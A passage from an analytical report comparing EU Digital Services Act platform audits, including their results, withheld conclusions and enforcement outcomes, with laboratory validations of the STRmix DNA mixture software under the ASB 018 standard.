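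The Commission doesn't have to act on a negative audit opinion. It can request information, open an investigation, announce a preliminary finding, accept binding commitments or impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Its regulation describes audits as "one among several sources of information" for regulators.

### How much evidence is enough

The regulation requires evidence to be relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion, and reliable in the auditor's professional judgement. These general conditions do not specify how many complaints an auditor should read or how long to observe an algorithm.

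The audited company also supplies much of the standard it is judged by. It gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. If a platform aims to answer 90% of complaints within ten days and does so, an auditor who thinks ten days is too slow can say so in a comment and still reach a positive conclusion.

Auditors also have some discretion over whether to test algorithms. The regulation's introductory recitals, which aren't binding, suggest simulated environments, automated data collection and deliberate attempts to make a system fail. The binding articles always require tests of the company's internal controls, but require tests of the algorithm itself only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers such tests necessary. An auditor who relies on the company's documents may therefore never test the algorithm,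 even when a test would have given reason for doubt.

DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audit results for a fairly simple duty, letting users declare that a post is advertising. The auditors of eight platforms popular with influencers interpreted this duty differently and checked it with different degrees of care, but found all eight compliant. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a hotel booking site and a video app need different tests, but it is harder to justify when auditors apply the same duty to similar platforms.

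### What the auditors reported

Companies published the first reports in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits. Every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares that round with the next:

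| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Duties judged positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties judged positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties judged negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025, only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive audit opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

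KPMG calls the change a steady improvement, but it audits platforms itself and so has an interest in showing that audits work. Its percentages for individual duties also leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor finds a failing in one audit and reaches no conclusion on the same duty in the next, the failing is no longer counted as negative, even if the company has changed nothing.

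#### Duties that nobody judged

When auditors reach no conclusion, it is often about the most serious risks. In 2025, they reached none for 17% of services on the duty to reduce systemic risks, and none for 14% on the duty to keep minors safe. The online shop Zalando's auditors said they lacked evidence, but for the large social networks the usual reason was that the Commission was already investigating.

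The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes the three large firms, had advised its members to withhold many conclusions in this situation, arguing that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The coalition's argument seems weak, because auditors can state what evidence they examined and base their conclusions on it. Withholding conclusions also removes the independent check on the companies whose conduct has worried the regulator most.

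FTI Consulting did not follow this advice when it audited X, formerly Twitter, in the first round. It was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risks. Among other failings, X could not produce the assessment it told FTI it had made of the risks from its use of data.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law means. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. X may have had other reasons for the change, and some EU audit rules require companies to rotate auditors. But the DSA allowed X to drop a critical auditor, while plants in the Gujarat experiment could not do so once researchers assigned their auditors at random.

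BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, though it had reached no negative conclusion on any single duty. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram responded to the same problem by giving no overall opinion. Comparing only the overall results would therefore show little about how these companies differ.

#### What the platforms changed

In the first round of audits, auditors reached negative conclusions on 13% to 25% of services, depending on the duty, for duties about recommendation algorithms. They reached none in the second round. Most platforms now disclose the main factors behind their recommendations and offer a version that doesn't use profiling, though many still don't explain how much each factor counts. Several platforms have stopped showing any advertisements to minors.

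Other results got worse. The DSA requires platforms to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. The share of negative conclusions on this duty rose from 15% to 43%.

The audits probably contributed to some of the improvements, since auditors had pointed out the same faults a year earlier. But the Commission was also questioning the companies about recommendations, advertising and children, and nobody has separated the two influences.

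Reports from the third round were still coming out in early December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. This is an improvement on benchmarks that each company writes for itself.

FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, and FTI rejected its argument that such checks would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites.

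### Testing what the algorithms do

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines how auditors checked algorithms in the first round of audits. It covers about 180 pages of reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and records the auditors' methods, evidence, stated limitations and conclusions for three duties.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
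|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show minors no advertisements based on profiling | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, without figures | Accepted the age that users state | Left TikTok's methods of determining age unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
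| Target no advertisements using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers can't select such data | Noted that advertisers' contracts make them responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocks forbidden keywords |

Even if all the checks in the last row succeeded, the algorithm could still target people by their health. For example, it could learn to show advertisements for diabetes products to users who watch videos about insulin, even though no advertiser had selected "diabetes" or used a forbidden word.

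Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok's auditors gave a negative conclusion where they admitted they couldn't tell whether the settings had worked throughout the period, while YouTube's gave a positive one on a claim about accuracy that came without figures. If this pattern is general, auditors who want to please a client have a reason not to mention what they couldn't check. But four reports from two firms are too few to show that it is, and the researchers couldn't read the confidential annexes, which may contain the missing figures.

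#### Simulated users

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add tests with simulated users, and they designed one but did not run it. One group of automated accounts would pose as users aged 14 to 17 and another as users aged 18 to 25. Both groups would have the same mix of interests, such as gaming or beauty. Each account would watch videos for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditors would count how many of the advertisements shown to each account matched its interests.

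This differs from the official audits, which mostly checked settings, documents and controls. It measures what the algorithm shows people, continues for weeks, and doesn't depend on the company's own account of its system, which can be wrong. The researchers cite a study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

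However, the proposed rule for interpreting the results needs work. The researchers would conclude that a platform profiles minors if the minors' accounts don't see significantly fewer matching advertisements than the adults' accounts. A small test could therefore lead them to this conclusion about a platform that doesn't profile minors. Suppose 10 of 50 advertisements match the minors' interests purely by chance, compared with 17 of 50 for adults. That difference isn't statistically significant, but the same difference in proportions would be very clear with 100 of 500 and 170 of 500.

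The test would also give no information about children who lie about their age. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users behave less naturally than real ones, that other researchers often can't reproduce the results of such studies, and that these tests can't assess how a company is run. They therefore propose adding the tests to the official audits. Official auditors could already run them, since the Commission's regulation mentions this kind of testing, and could use their access to check the results against the platform's internal records.

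### Whether any audit led to a penalty

By January 2026, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the DSA, and KPMG counted 15 that had led to investigations. Two of these cases had ended in commitments and one in a fine, and five had reached preliminary findings.

The known history of the completed cases points to other evidence:

- **TikTok** withdrew a programme that rewarded people for watching videos. It made this commitment in August 2024, before the first audit reports came out.
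- **LinkedIn** stopped letting advertisers target people using sensitive data in June 2024, also before the first reports. Civil society groups had complained to the Commission.
- **X** received a €120 million fine in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. The Commission had opened that investigation in December 2023, about a year before FTI's report appeared. The decision rests on the Commission's own legal findings, according to Albert, and by then the Commission had not ruled on the systemic-risk duties that FTI thought X had broken.

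In 2026, the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. Public accounts of the fine don't link it to an audit. In the first round of audits, AliExpress's auditor had reached no conclusion on systemic risks because the Commission was already investigating. In November, the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the DSA.

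Nobody has shown that an audit finding started or decided any of these cases. The audits may still have helped in ways the public can't see, since officials receive the full reports. According to Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, the Commission and national regulators spent a year searching the first reports and the companies' own risk assessments for common risks. This is a use of audits, but a much weaker one than penalizing a company because of a negative conclusion. The clearest influence so far is that of investigations on audits, since an investigation often leads the auditor to withhold a conclusion.

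### Software that interprets mixed DNA

A swab from a crime scene may contain DNA from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how strongly such a mixture points to a particular suspect. The analyst enters the DNA data from the swab and the suspect, along with an estimate of how many people contributed, and the software calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10,000 means that the DNA data are 10,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if an unknown person did instead. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect did not contribute.

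STRmix, one of the two leading forensic DNA programs, had been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide by March 2025, according to its makers. Before a laboratory uses such a program, it must carry out an internal validation, which Jin and colleagues treat as an audit. They compared five of these validations, all of STRmix, with ASB 018, a 2020 standard from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences Standards Board.

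#### What the standard requires

ASB 018 requires laboratories to "address" the software's accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision. Sensitivity is how reliably it links true contributors to a sample, specificity is how reliably it excludes everyone else, and precision is how similar its results are when it analyses the same data again. Laboratories must also evaluate the information analysts enter and "consider" what happens when an analyst gets the number of contributors wrong. Their samples must represent the casework they intend to do, and they must carry out "sufficient" studies.

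According to the standard and its factsheet, validation should establish the software's limitations, meaning the kinds of sample for which it is unreliable. But laboratories aren't required to write those limitations down or to decide beforehand what error rate they would accept.

#### What the laboratories reported

The reports came from New York City (which supplied two), Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County in Florida. In one of the New York validations, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software sometimes wrongly excluded a true contributor as a result. The Maryland and Palm Beach laboratories avoided this source of error in their main tests by giving the software the correct number, which an analyst in a real case doesn't know.

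The amount of testing also varied. To measure precision, Maryland used one four-person sample, while New York used eight samples with two to five contributors. None of the reports explained why its samples were sufficient.

Maryland found that the software wrongly pointed to non-contributors in up to 1.3% of comparisons and missed true contributors in up to 16%, and described this performance as "expected". At the 1.3% rate, a laboratory that compared 1,000 innocent people with similar samples would get about 13 results wrongly pointing to them, though some of those likelihood ratios might be only slightly above 1. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could reasonably disagree about whether that rate is acceptable, but Maryland had not set a limit in advance.

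None of the five laboratories used the errors it found to rule out any kind of sample. A New York report stated that false matches were "not a failure of STRmix", and Colorado advised analysts to be cautious.

#### Compliance without an answer

The wording of ASB 018 lets a laboratory test accuracy and analyst mistakes separately, without measuring how often those mistakes produce a wrong answer. The laboratory can measure accuracy using the correct number of contributors, then enter a wrong number in a separate exercise and note whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls.

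Suppose police find a faint mixture of DNA from four people, two of them brothers. Relatives share more DNA, which makes false matches more likely, so the court needs to know whether the software is reliable for mixtures like this. The laboratory can truthfully tell the court that its validation complied with ASB 018, even if the validation never tested such a mixture.

Jin and colleagues read the standard as permissively as possible, so a strict assessor might have failed some of the reports. Three of the five reports predate the standard, and only Maryland's includes a claim of compliance. The older reports could still pass, which suggests that ASB 018 required little that laboratories weren't already doing. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving this software, so they know it well but have a professional stake in the dispute. The researchers estimate that about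 100 such reports exist, but the public repository they used held only these five.

### Criteria, readers and the power to act

| | Platform audits | DNA software validations |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the criteria | EU law sets the duties, and the auditor builds criteria on the platform's benchmarks | A standards board sets general requirements, and the laboratory decides what is sufficient |
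| Who reads the report | The Commission and national regulators in full, the public in an edited version | The laboratory, and judges and lawyers in cases where the software matters |
| Who can act on it | The platform, and the Commission through orders and fines | The laboratory by limiting its use of the software, and a judge by excluding evidence |

In both cases, the audited organisation has a lot of influence over the standard it must meet. The DSA has the stronger regulator, because one Commission decision can change a service for everyone in the EU. But a user harmed by a platform can't count on using the audit in court, because, as Peers notes, judges haven't yet settled whether individuals can sue platforms for breaking the DSA.

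A criminal defendant's lawyer has a strong incentive to look for weaknesses in the validation, and the judge can act on them immediately. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories had validated. The courts could do this only because the laboratories had set a range. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards, including those of ASB 018's publisher, in favour of admitting the evidence. A validation that complies with the standards but sets no limits therefore helps the prosecution get the evidence admitted and gives the defence less to challenge.
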